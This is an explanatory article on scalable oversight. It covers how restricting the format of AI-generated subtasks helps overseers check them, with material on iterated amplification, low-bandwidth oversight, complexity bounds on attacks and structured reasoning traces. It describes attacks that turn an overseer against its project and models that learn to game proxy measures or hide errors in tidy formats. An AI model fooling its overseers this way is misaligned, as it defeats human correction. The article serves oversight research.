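# Restricting the format of AI-generated subtasks so that overseers can check them

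## Why an overseer would restrict the form of a subtask

A format restriction is a rule about the form an AI system's work must take. It might cap the length of each piece of work, list the kinds of step allowed, or name the fields the system must fill in. Researchers study such rules as one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how a person or a weaker AI model can supervise a more capable model. The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept a piece of work.

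Training a model requires a way to judge its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but neither can readily score a plan for a city's transit system. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can't perform them and can't take in enough of the situation to judge somebody else's attempt. An overseer could in principle wait for results, but it takes about a decade to find out whether a transit system was a good idea. The usual substitute is a short-term measure such as user satisfaction, and a model trained hard on such a measure may learn to raise it without doing the job.

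More effort from the overseer does not reliably close the gap. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalyzed data from an earlier, more hopeful study and concluded that its human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

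### Judging the work in pieces

If a task is too big for an overseer to judge as a whole, the overseer might judge parts of it. Splitting a task into subtasks that people can do and judge separately is called decomposition. Christiano and his co-authors used it in a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a hard question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion, and the person uses that answer to write the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. The model then trains to predict, in a single step, the answers that the person and the copies reached together. The person therefore starts the next round of training with a slightly better assistant and can take on slightly harder questions.

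The method requires that a person can identify clear smaller components within a piece of a task and can do very small instances unaided, according to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). For example, a person could split the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways those attacks might interact, and continue splitting until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

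In the 2018 experiments, however, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human who would split up the tasks, which were five toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned all five almost as fast as one that trained on the true answers. Christiano and colleagues said the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, questions the underlying hypothesis that small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture can add up to the solution of a hard problem. It cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win over a large crowd of coordinated amateurs as a reason to think they sometimes can't, but adds that decomposition would still be useful for verifying the output of systems at about human level.

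The 2018 paper also anticipated that a sophisticated enough model might take over choosing subquestions. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) make this the centre of their proposal in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* because they consider human splitting hard to scale. They would train a planner, a model that writes the subtasks and combines the results. According to the project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, the planner must write its subtasks "in a constrained format".

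That requirement matters more when a model splits the task, because the overseer has only the wording of each subtask to go on, whereas a person who writes her own subquestions knows what she meant by them.

### What free prose leaves open

In the network example, "Consider attacks on the servers" is too vague for a subtask, though it would be a reasonable note from one engineer to another. Almost any paragraph about servers would satisfy it, so an overseer has no grounds for rejecting a bad one. The instruction to consider how the attacks might interact depends on the results of the two previous subtasks, and a worker who hasn't seen those results will have to guess them. Only the question about the log file gives the worker something specific to examine and has an answer that could be wrong.

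Assumptions are harder to spot because the text seems complete without them. Christiano and his co-authors split the comparison of two transit designs into several parts. One part, comparing total costs, includes a separate item for deciding how to trade off immediate against distant costs. If a planner omitted that item, whoever compared the costs would still have to choose a trade-off, perhaps without noticing. The overseer would see two totals, with no sign that a value judgment had determined which was larger.

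So splitting shortens what the overseer has to judge without making it any easier to judge well.

### Legible and checkable

Work is legible when the overseer finds it easy to understand, and checkable when the overseer can reliably accept it if it is correct and reject it if it is not. Work can have either property without the other, but researchers often use the words interchangeably. For example, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured a solution's legibility by how accurately people judged it under time pressure, which is closer to checkability.

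Fluent explanations are a common example of work that is easy to read but hard to check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while people who also read an argument for each answer accepted 66.0%. Part of that rise was justified, since acceptance of right answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%. But the reported accuracy figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to about 58%. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, that difference is only about five judgments, so the safer reading is that the explanations did not help people catch errors. A group that read arguments both for and against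 each answer accepted about 47% of the wrong ones, which hints that the required form of a text can matter.

Conversation seems no better at helping people tell true answers from false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked briefly with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer, and the experiment found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when the answer was true.

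In a now-famous opposite case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There is no paper to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independent programs accepted it, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib, Lean's expert-vetted library. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, even though it is about as illegible as mathematics gets.

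### Completeness and soundness

Researchers borrowed a more exact definition of checkability from the theory of interactive proofs. It requires completeness, which means that the overseer accepts all of the model's correct work, and soundness, which means that the overseer never accepts incorrect work, however persuasive it is.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the cleanest symbols. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution. Write c(x, z) = 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π(x) be the solution that the model actually writes, and let v(x, z) be the overseer's verdict, from 0 for reject to 1 for accept. Then:

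- Completeness: for every x, if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every possible solution z′, if c(x, z′) = 0, then v(x, z′) = 0.

An overseer can satisfy completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Kirchner's team defined completeness to require that the model itself be correct, so a model that sometimes got problems wrong could not count as checkable. Kim and Lee dropped this requirement because a model can fail on some problems and still write checkable work on the rest. Nobody expects a person or a neural network to meet either condition perfectly. In practice, Kirchner's team looked for a high acceptance rate for correct work and a low one for wrong solutions from a model they had trained to mislead.

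When the overseer's verdict serves as a training signal, accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rejecting good work only withholds a reward, while accepting bad work teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards.

A fixed format helps with soundness, which concerns every text that anybody could write, including the most misleading. An overseer who rejects everything outside the format can dismiss most of those texts unread, and needs good judgment only for the wrong solutions that fit the format. The restriction harms completeness, which concerns only the solutions that the model writes, if the model has a correct solution that cannot be written in the format.

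### A vaccine order

Take a clinic that needs 240 usable doses of a vaccine, expects 5% of the doses it orders to go to waste, and pays £18 a dose. A model might write:

> The clinic needs 240 usable doses. About 5% of doses go to waste, so we add a 5% margin and order 252. At £18 a dose, the order costs £4,536 and covers the clinic's needs after expected losses.

Every sum in the paragraph is right, and the conclusion is wrong. The waste is 5% of what the clinic orders, and the margin is 5% of what it needs. If 5% of 252 doses go to waste, 239.4 remain. Here the slip costs one dose; in an order for 24,000 it would leave the clinic 60 short. Here is the same work as two subtasks, each with declared inputs, an operation and an output:

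| Subtask | Inputs | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doses to order | Usable doses needed: 240. Wastage rate: 0.05 | Divide doses needed by (1 − wastage rate), then round up | 240 / 0.95 = 252.6…, so 253 |
| 2. Cost of order | Doses to order: 253, from subtask 1. Price per dose: £18 | Multiply | 253 × 18 = £4,554 |

An overseer who knows only arithmetic can redo both lines and catch a wrong quotient, a failure to round up, or a cost worked out from 240 doses when subtask 1 gave 253. Redoing the arithmetic might not catch the slip in the paragraph, because a planner could have declared "multiply by 1.05" as its operation and then multiplied correctly. But the format puts that choice in its own cell, where the overseer can test it by working backwards. 95% of 253 is 240.35, which is enough, while 95% of 252 is only 239.4. This test takes slightly more than arithmetic, since the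 overseer has to know that a wastage rate is a percentage of all the doses, including the wasted ones.

An overseer who checks the table can't catch a wrong input. If the clinic loses 10% of its doses, it needs 267 at a cost of £4,806, but the table would look just as tidy with the 5% figure. The overseer also can't see a step that was left out. The calculation treats 5% as certain, when it is an average. If each dose has an independent 5% chance of going to waste, an order of 253 will leave fewer than 240 usable doses about two times in five. A clinic that must not run out needs another subtask, and checking the existing two would not reveal that.

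Machine-checked mathematics has the same weakness. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and its writer forgot to exclude it. He also counted about 38 papers, among 290 that OpenAI had released with Lean code, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's written argument about the Navier-Stokes equations does not correspond to the Lean proof released with it, so checking the Lean proof does not check the written argument. Similarly, an overseer who approves the clinic's table has not approved anything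 in the paragraph.

### What a format can restrict

The vaccine table combines several rules that a designer could impose separately. There are five things a format can restrict:

1. The amount the overseer reads. Whoever checks subtask 2 needs two inputs, an operation and an output, and never sees the clinic's correspondence. Iterated amplification already had a version of this, in which the person looked only at small parts of a long document.
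2. The vocabulary of steps. The planner may divide, round up and multiply. It may not "adjust" or "allow for".
3. The parts written for a machine to check. With the quantities in fields of their own, a program can recompute every output, and the overseer can spend its attention on the inputs.
4. The test attached to a subtask. Subtask 1 could carry the condition that 95% of the order must be at least 240, which an order of 252 fails.
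5. The ways pieces may be combined. Subtask 2 may take its number of doses only from subtask 1. Mai and colleagues suggest a general rule of this sort, under which pieces may join only in simple structures such as sequences or trees.

Each restriction removes ways to hide an error, but also ways to express a correct solution. Suppose the supplier charges £18 for each of the first 200 doses and £16 for each one after that. The correct total for 253 doses is £4,448, but a planner that may only divide, round up and multiply can't write this calculation directly. It could give up, leaving the clinic without the correct total, or it could enter £17.58 as the price per dose, which the supplier never quoted. An overseer who knows only arithmetic would check the multiplication and find nothing wrong.

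## Limiting how much the overseer reads

Christiano has proposed a much stricter limit on reading than the one in the vaccine table. The overseer may only ever see inputs from a small, finite set and must pass everything else along unread. The limit covers the original question, the answers to subtasks, and any document the task is about.

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, named this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a person gets a request in ordinary language, has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it, reads as much as the time allows and hands parts of the work to assistants. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to picture, and people could try it today. But Saunders warned that anyone who finds iterated amplification plausible for those reasons shouldn't also take comfort from Christiano's optimism, because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth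 version was more likely to be secure.

### Attacks on an overseer

Christiano's main reason for limiting how much the overseer reads is security, though short inputs are also easier to judge. He uses "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the people it works for. Saunders suggested that an attack on a human overseer could be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or some human counterpart of an adversarial example (an input altered slightly so that a neural network misreads it). A wrong answer that reads well leads to one bad verdict, whereas a successful attack makes the overseer stop trying to give good verdicts.

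Adding more overseers doesn't help much. Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which goes wrong by chance one day in a million. A large group will rarely have more than one bad member at a time, so the rest can limit the damage. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade ten copies if they all see it. A corrupted copy can also repeat the argument in its messages to the others, so the danger grows with the number of copies a task uses.

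An attack on the overseer can occur without anyone planning it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has criticized Christiano's method in detail, pointed out that training itself searches for outputs that the overseer rates highly. If a line of reasoning on an unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment, training will reinforce it. The model has no hostile intentions in this case, so inspecting it for them will not reveal the problem.

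An argument that could turn a careful person against her own project presumably takes more than ten words. Sensible ten-word messages are also few enough that people could look for the dangerous ones in advance, which they could never do for essays.

### Working on text that nobody reads whole

Christiano calls his procedure for working under such a limit meta-execution. It stores all information in messages, each made up of text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. An overseer sees a message's text and pointers, but not what the pointers lead to. In one of his examples, an agent asks for the smallest element in "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]", where each bracketed colour stands for another message. The agent that asks doesn't know what is on the list or how long it is.

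From there the agent can look at another part of the tree of messages, create a new agent, send an agent a message and see the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. Every look and every message uses part of a fixed budget, such as a billion operations for the whole task. The system also extracts the final answer in pieces. To turn a message into a string of text, it requests the first character and then the rest. To get a whole number, it can query whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd.

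Suppose the task is to find out whether a ten-page letter contains a threat. The overseer can ask one copy of the AI about the first half and another about the second, and the copies can keep splitting the text until each reads only a few words. This works if the letter contains the words "pay or we publish". If the threat is clear only when three polite paragraphs are read together, finding it requires a cleverer way to split the question.

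### The complexity argument

To argue that such a group is harder to attack than a single reader, Christiano needs a way to measure how complex a query is, where a query is anything one can ask the overseer. He imagines picking queries at random by a mixture of methods. Sometimes he types a random string, and sometimes he asks about an event in his own life. Half the time he picks a random query, considers how he would answer it, and outputs one of the subqueries that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

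k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A query that comes up about once in a thousand tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up about once in a million has 20. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, at most 2ᵏ different queries can have a complexity of k bits or less. Capping complexity therefore also caps the number of different inputs an overseer can see.

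Let k⁰ be the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to split any further, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so that no foundational query is an attack.
2. When the group receives a query of complexity kᴬ or more, it splits the query into simpler pieces until every piece is below kᴬ.
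3. No member reads anything complex enough to be an attack, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on a person.
4. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack. After enough rounds, any remaining attack is too complex for anybody to find.

Step 2 requires subqueries to be simpler than the queries they come from. A shorter subquery isn't necessarily simpler, because k measures how rare a query is, and a short string of random letters can be rarer than a long question about the weather.

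Take a subquery Q′ that could arise from any of several parent queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has N subqueries. The random process chooses to go through a parent half the time, picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ from among its N subqueries. That route has a probability of µ(Qᵢ)/2N. Adding up the routes through every parent, and allowing for other ways to arrive at Q′, gives

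µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

So Q′ is sure to be simpler than all its parents as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability. If N is 16, that limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Someone who sees only the subquery must then have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which parent it came from, so the subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If there are 100 equally likely parents and N is 16, the subquery is at least 100/32, or about three times, as probable as each parent, so its complexity is at least 1.6 bits lower. If there are only ten parents, the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction. If a planner wrote "When did the bank failures that deepened the Great Depression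 happen?", the subquery would contain most of the parent and be hardly any safer to read. Subtasks must be specific about what to do, as the network example showed, but for this argument to hold, they must also reveal very little about why the answer is needed.

Christiano did not think he had found the right definition of complexity and expected somebody to improve on it. He also noted that a group may misbehave even if each member takes only harmless steps, a problem that no measure of complexity can solve.

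### How many inputs are safe

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming it of 10³⁰. He was unsure where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each size:

| | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | About 27 bits | About 100 bits |
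| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit allows more words of typical English than of arbitrary words, because most sequences of words never occur in English and each word therefore carries less information. The allowance is still tiny. The paragraph in which the model worked out the vaccine order has 38 words, which is the size Christiano considered unsafe.

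He thought people could test the smaller set directly. One person generating a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He guessed that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Their year's work would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, a range that includes the target of 100 million. At the pessimistic end, they would need five years to reach the target. For 10³⁰ queries, they would need 500 billion billion years even at the optimistic rate.

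Christiano said he would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but his figures are intuitions about a test that somebody could run. Even if the search found nothing, Wei Dai's worry would partly remain, because a training process may search for flaws much more thoroughly than ten people can.

### A lookup table in place of a person

If an overseer can receive only a finite number of inputs, a lookup table of their responses could replace them. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could together do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Christiano accepts the comparison and describes an "impoverished overseer" that can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hopes that enough uses of such a table could still produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

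The great advantage of a table is that people can check all of it. Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) noted in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that the only way to verify a property of a model's behaviour, as opposed to its inner workings, is to test every input. An overseer who reads essays has far too many possible inputs for that. If there are only 10⁸ inputs, testing them at 30 seconds each would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a few hundred people could finish in a year or two.

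But the table also shows how much human judgment the restriction excludes. People rely on knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task, and a low-bandwidth overseer can't use any of it. Somebody must instead work out in advance how to do the task explicitly, in steps of a few words each. Saunders concluded that the AI would learn from explicit reasoning that humans had to work out first, and so would not really be learning to reason from humans. The problems he listed to solve beforehand included how to split tasks safely and how to approach difficult philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth overseer could leave some of these until they came up.

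### Translating a sentence in pieces

Wei Dai gives translation as an example of what would be lost. A person who has read a great deal of French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. She can use this skill only by reading the sentence, so if no translator may read the whole sentence, no amount of collaboration will replace it.

Christiano concedes this but proposes to keep splitting tasks. He says the quality of translation will fall, and after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and have nothing better to suggest than consulting a dictionary. He replies that French is a fact about the world, and the system can get facts from outside, including from human translators. The system must keep the ability to learn from such sources and use them well. He admits that relying on outside information brings its own risks, so a system that consults a translator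 still needs a way to determine how far to trust the translator.

Suppose instead that the overseers try to translate by applying explicit linguistics. If linguists are wrong about some concept, every copy will make the same mistake, and a vote among the copies won't reveal it. One remedy is to make the background knowledge an input that the system revises when its translations get poor feedback. The system could then correct a bad theory of French, but only if the feedback comes from someone who can judge whole sentences.

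The same difficulty is larger in science. A researcher may need a week to absorb what others have found, so if each worker spends only minutes on the problem, nobody will ever be ready to take the next step. Christiano answers that a group can divide a theory among its members, with each person responsible for one constraint. He argues that anything people can formalize can be divided this way, and that intuition mainly makes the work faster. Speed matters less than it seems, because the trained model learns to give the group's answer directly.

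He suggests using a brute-force search through possible solutions in place of flashes of insight. He points out that this reintroduces the original danger, because a powerful search may find a "solution" that works by attacking whoever evaluates it. The scheme's security then depends on whether the group can split the evaluation into small enough pieces, which he regards as an open question.

### Identifying a cat from single pixels

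Vision looks like an even worse case than translation, since people recognize a cat at a glance and can't say how. Christiano tried a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who works on debate as a way to supervise AI. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in an image that the judge can't see. One says the image shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If the other disputes the ears, the first makes a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at.

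After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that a group of low-bandwidth overseers could classify images by following the same tree of claims from the bottom up.

The game shows how a judge who reads only a few bits can settle a dispute about a picture of any size. But three rounds played by the person who proposed the idea are closer to a worked example than an experiment. The judge also has to accept every step of the argument from the pixel to the conclusion, including the step from pointy ears to a cat rather than a fox. A debater who knows what foxes look like can challenge that step, so a judge who lacks this knowledge depends on an opponent who has it.

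### Doubts about keeping up with ordinary training

A safe method is of little use if developers can get much better results without it. Hubinger told Wei Dai that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, and said elsewhere that he doubted it could do very much. According to Wei Dai, Christiano was evenly split between high and low bandwidth when he last discussed the choice. After setting out the distinction, Saunders was more nervous about whether the whole approach would work.

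One difficulty is that people who each see only a few words may be able to do a complex task only by following the steps of a computer program that none of them understands. Hubinger thought that instructing them not to do this would keep the group safe. It would also reduce the number of tasks the group could do.

Hubinger preferred to filter out strange inputs and let the overseer read the rest in full. Unlike a cap on length, such a filter has to recognize an attack to stop it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) study the limits of filters on AI systems in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, but they focus on harmful content rather than a corrupted overseer.

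### Experiments with readers of fragments

Researchers can more easily test whether people judge well from fragments than whether they can resist attacks. Saunders observed that if high-bandwidth oversight fails at a task, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, so it makes sense to start with large fragments. Ought (2020), a research organization where he worked, did this with Roger Ebert's film reviews.

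An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, out of subclaims and short supporting quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step of the case and did not see the review itself. Some judges read the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely it was to be true if the subclaims were. Others read one subclaim with its quotes. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

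The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, whose full cases totalled 207 steps. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full cases, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This is good soundness but poor completeness, which is better than the reverse if the verdicts are used to train a model. Overall, the method judged 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting everything.

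That result depends on settings that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Each step had about seven ratings, and the chosen rule in effect required the lowest to be above 23%, so a single sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. Under a less unusual rule, which required the 25th percentile of the ratings to be above 50%, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, giving most of the false claims an average rating above 50%. It is also unclear whether the extra splitting helped. Cases with quotes directly under the main claim and no subclaims reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

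The mistakes show what short quotes can leave out. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one is a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and no short quote could correct the first impression. In eight of the nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they had failed to notice that part of it had no support. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film had spread, but because of its artistic view of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and no sentence in the review says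 what the reviewer was not glad about.

These judges read far more than Christiano's limit would allow. The experiment's quotes were about 200 characters long, or roughly 35 words, and each judge saw several such texts at once. The experiment also tested only whether people misjudge evidence, and nobody tried to turn a judge against the project. It therefore supports the worry about lost context but doesn't measure the security gain that is supposed to make up for that loss.

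A fuller exchange of arguments may not make up for the missing context either. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested people who had limited access to a passage and could abstain if they felt unsure. Reading arguments and counter-arguments about the answer did not help them answer the questions.

Ought proposed letting the second expert explain objections in words. It also proposed making each step simpler, which would require larger trees of claims. Larger trees could hold more of the missing context, but they give judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges accept each valid step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, they accept a true claim with four steps about 66% of the time and one with 40 steps about 1.5% of the time.

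## Naming each step with its inputs and outputs

An overseer who reads only part of a piece of work needs to see the right part. Ought's judges wrongly concluded that the activists in a film were teenagers because the evidence against this was scattered through a review they couldn't read. Some formats address this problem by making the writer state what each step depends on. A step can still contain any judgment that can be expressed in ordinary language. Fuller versions also require the writer to choose each step's name from a fixed list and state its inputs and outputs.

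People who check ordinary model reasoning seem to want something similar. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people about looking for errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Several complained that the reasoning was too long, and four had trouble tracing premises to conclusions, particularly where the model had branched off or corrected itself.

### Citing premises

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang et al., 2023) introduced an early version of this idea, a format called Natural Program that identifies statements only by number. The model first lists and numbers the facts in a question. It then numbers its own reasoning steps and begins each one by citing the earlier statements it relies on. To check a step, a model reads only that step and the statements it cites.

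The team tried this with GPT-3.5 as both writer and checker on six kinds of problem. Each test used 50 valid pieces of reasoning and 50 faulty ones. The averages were:

| What the checker saw | Valid reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the reasoning at once, in ordinary prose | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with every earlier statement | 66% | 48% | 57% |
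| One step with only the statements it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |

A checker that read a whole chain of reasoning at once approved nearly every chain. Checking step by step made it more critical, but it also rejected a third of the valid reasoning until the citations were used to filter out irrelevant statements. Even with this filtering, its accuracy fell to 53% without a worked example of how to check. The method failed on a task that required joining the last letters of several words, where the checker caught only 6% of the faulty reasoning. Each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there are no irrelevant statements to filter out.

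Using the checker to filter answers slightly lowered accuracy, partly because it rejected right answers with bad citations. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected its answer. Ling and his co-authors were content with that rejection because they wanted rigorous reasoning more than right answers, but an overseer who only wants the rainfall figure would lose a correct answer.

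One model can solve a problem in its usual way and leave another to add the citations afterwards. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) used this method on mathematics problems, linking each step to its premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Checking each step against its premises alone improved the identification of errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. The links also distinguish a step that is wrong in itself from a sound step that rests on an earlier mistake.

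An overseer can get some of the benefit from free prose by having a second model add the links afterwards, which weakens the case for restricting the writer. But GPT-4o found only about 94% of the premises in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems, and one missing premise can make a good step impossible to verify. Links added later are also the second model's guess about the reasoning, while the overseer can at least hold the writer to links it supplied itself.

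### Steps as function calls

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) also names the steps. In its method, Program Trace Prompting, the prompt contains a few examples of reasoning, laid out as if a Python program had printed a record of its run, and a description of each function, including its input and output types. The prompt includes no code, and for many tasks nobody could write it.

One task is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible. If the sentence says that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown, the trace calls a step named `sport_for` on the player and gets "soccer". It calls the same step on "scored a touchdown" and gets "NFL football and rugby". A step named `consistent_sports` then compares the two results and returns False. No short program can give the sport of every athlete, but a language model can fill in the answer as though such a program existed.

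A 2024 Claude Sonnet model averaged 86.4% on 23 varied tasks in this format and 85.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though many smaller models did worse in the format. More than 99% of the calls were well formed, and the model never invented a step name.

The format also let Cohen and Cohen see where wrong answers came from. In 78% of the wrong traces, they found a step with a wrong output. In the other 22%, no single step was clearly at fault. For example, one trace correctly found that Cazorla plays soccer, but then passed "rugby" to the comparison, which correctly reported that rugby is consistent with a touchdown. An overseer who judged the three steps separately would approve them all. A program could catch this mistake by checking that each input matches an earlier output, but not if the inputs were mixed into a paragraph of prose.

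### Inputs declared and inputs used

Unlike a Python function, which can use only the inputs it receives, a language model can use anything earlier in the text. Cohen and Cohen showed this by removing the first input from `consistent_sports`, which left the step with only one of the two sports it had to compare. The model still made only three errors in 190 cases, compared with five before the change, because it could read the missing sport a few lines up.

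They then ran the damaged step by itself, with the earlier lines hidden from the model, and put the result back into the trace. The new output matched the old one only 56.8% of the time, but the final answers were just as accurate as before. When the model continued the trace, it often added another `consistent_sports` call and got the comparison right.

Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its name and its declared inputs. If Fᵢ is the name of step i, Xᵢ its inputs and Yᵢ its output, the condition is

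P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | F≤ᵢ, X≤ᵢ, Y<ᵢ)

The right-hand side includes everything in the trace before the output. If the two sides are equal, the earlier text doesn't affect the output once the inputs are known. To test a step, the researchers replaced its output with one produced in isolation, let the model finish, and checked whether the number of steps, their order or the accuracy of the answer changed. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, only three showed a clear change, and the test itself may have caused one of those. Of seven steps from more algorithmic tasks, one was not modular, one probably was not, and three gave unclear results. The test can reveal a hidden input but can't prove that none exists.

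Declared inputs matter most when the overseer can't check a step's output herself. If she knows that soccer doesn't involve touchdowns, she can approve a step with that output however the model arrived at it. But if a step takes three measurements and returns an estimate of a patient's risk that she can't redo, the declared inputs are her main reason to think the estimate didn't depend on something else, such as the patient's race or the answer the planner was aiming for. They are a weak reason, because the model could read the patient's whole file.

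An overseer can also ask whether a cited source supports a claim as strongly as the writer suggests. In the format from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), each claim cites numbered passages and may state a confidence, o. A checking model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the text, once with the cited passages blanked out (p₀) and once with the full text (p₁). The audit compares two quantities:

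- Evidence required: D(o, p₀)
- Evidence supplied: D(p₁, p₀)

Here D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which measures in bits how far the probability a is from b. Suppose the writer is 95% confident, and the passages raise the checker's estimate from 50% to 70%. That confidence requires about 0.71 bits, but the passages supply only about 0.12, so the audit flags the step. This tests whether the evidence justifies the claim, but the writer might still have reached the claim in some other way.

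### Training the format into a model

Program Trace Prompting needs a long prompt with examples for every task. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead trained models, which they call semi-structured reasoning models, to use a similar format by default. The models' traces use Python-like syntax to name each step and mark its inputs and outputs, but no computer runs them. The models first learned by imitating example traces. They then tried many problems in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and part of the reward was for keeping to the format.

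Since every step has the same fields, a trace works like a small database, and an audit can be a query over it. One of the team's examples involves the SIRS score, which doctors use to look for signs of inflammation throughout the body. The score gives a point for each of four rules that a patient meets, concerning temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells. Take a patient with a temperature of 38.6 °C, a heart rate of 104, a breathing rate of 24 and a normal white-cell count. The first three are all high enough to earn a point, so the score is 3. A simplified trace with a mistake might look like this:

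```
Calling list_rules('SIRS score')...
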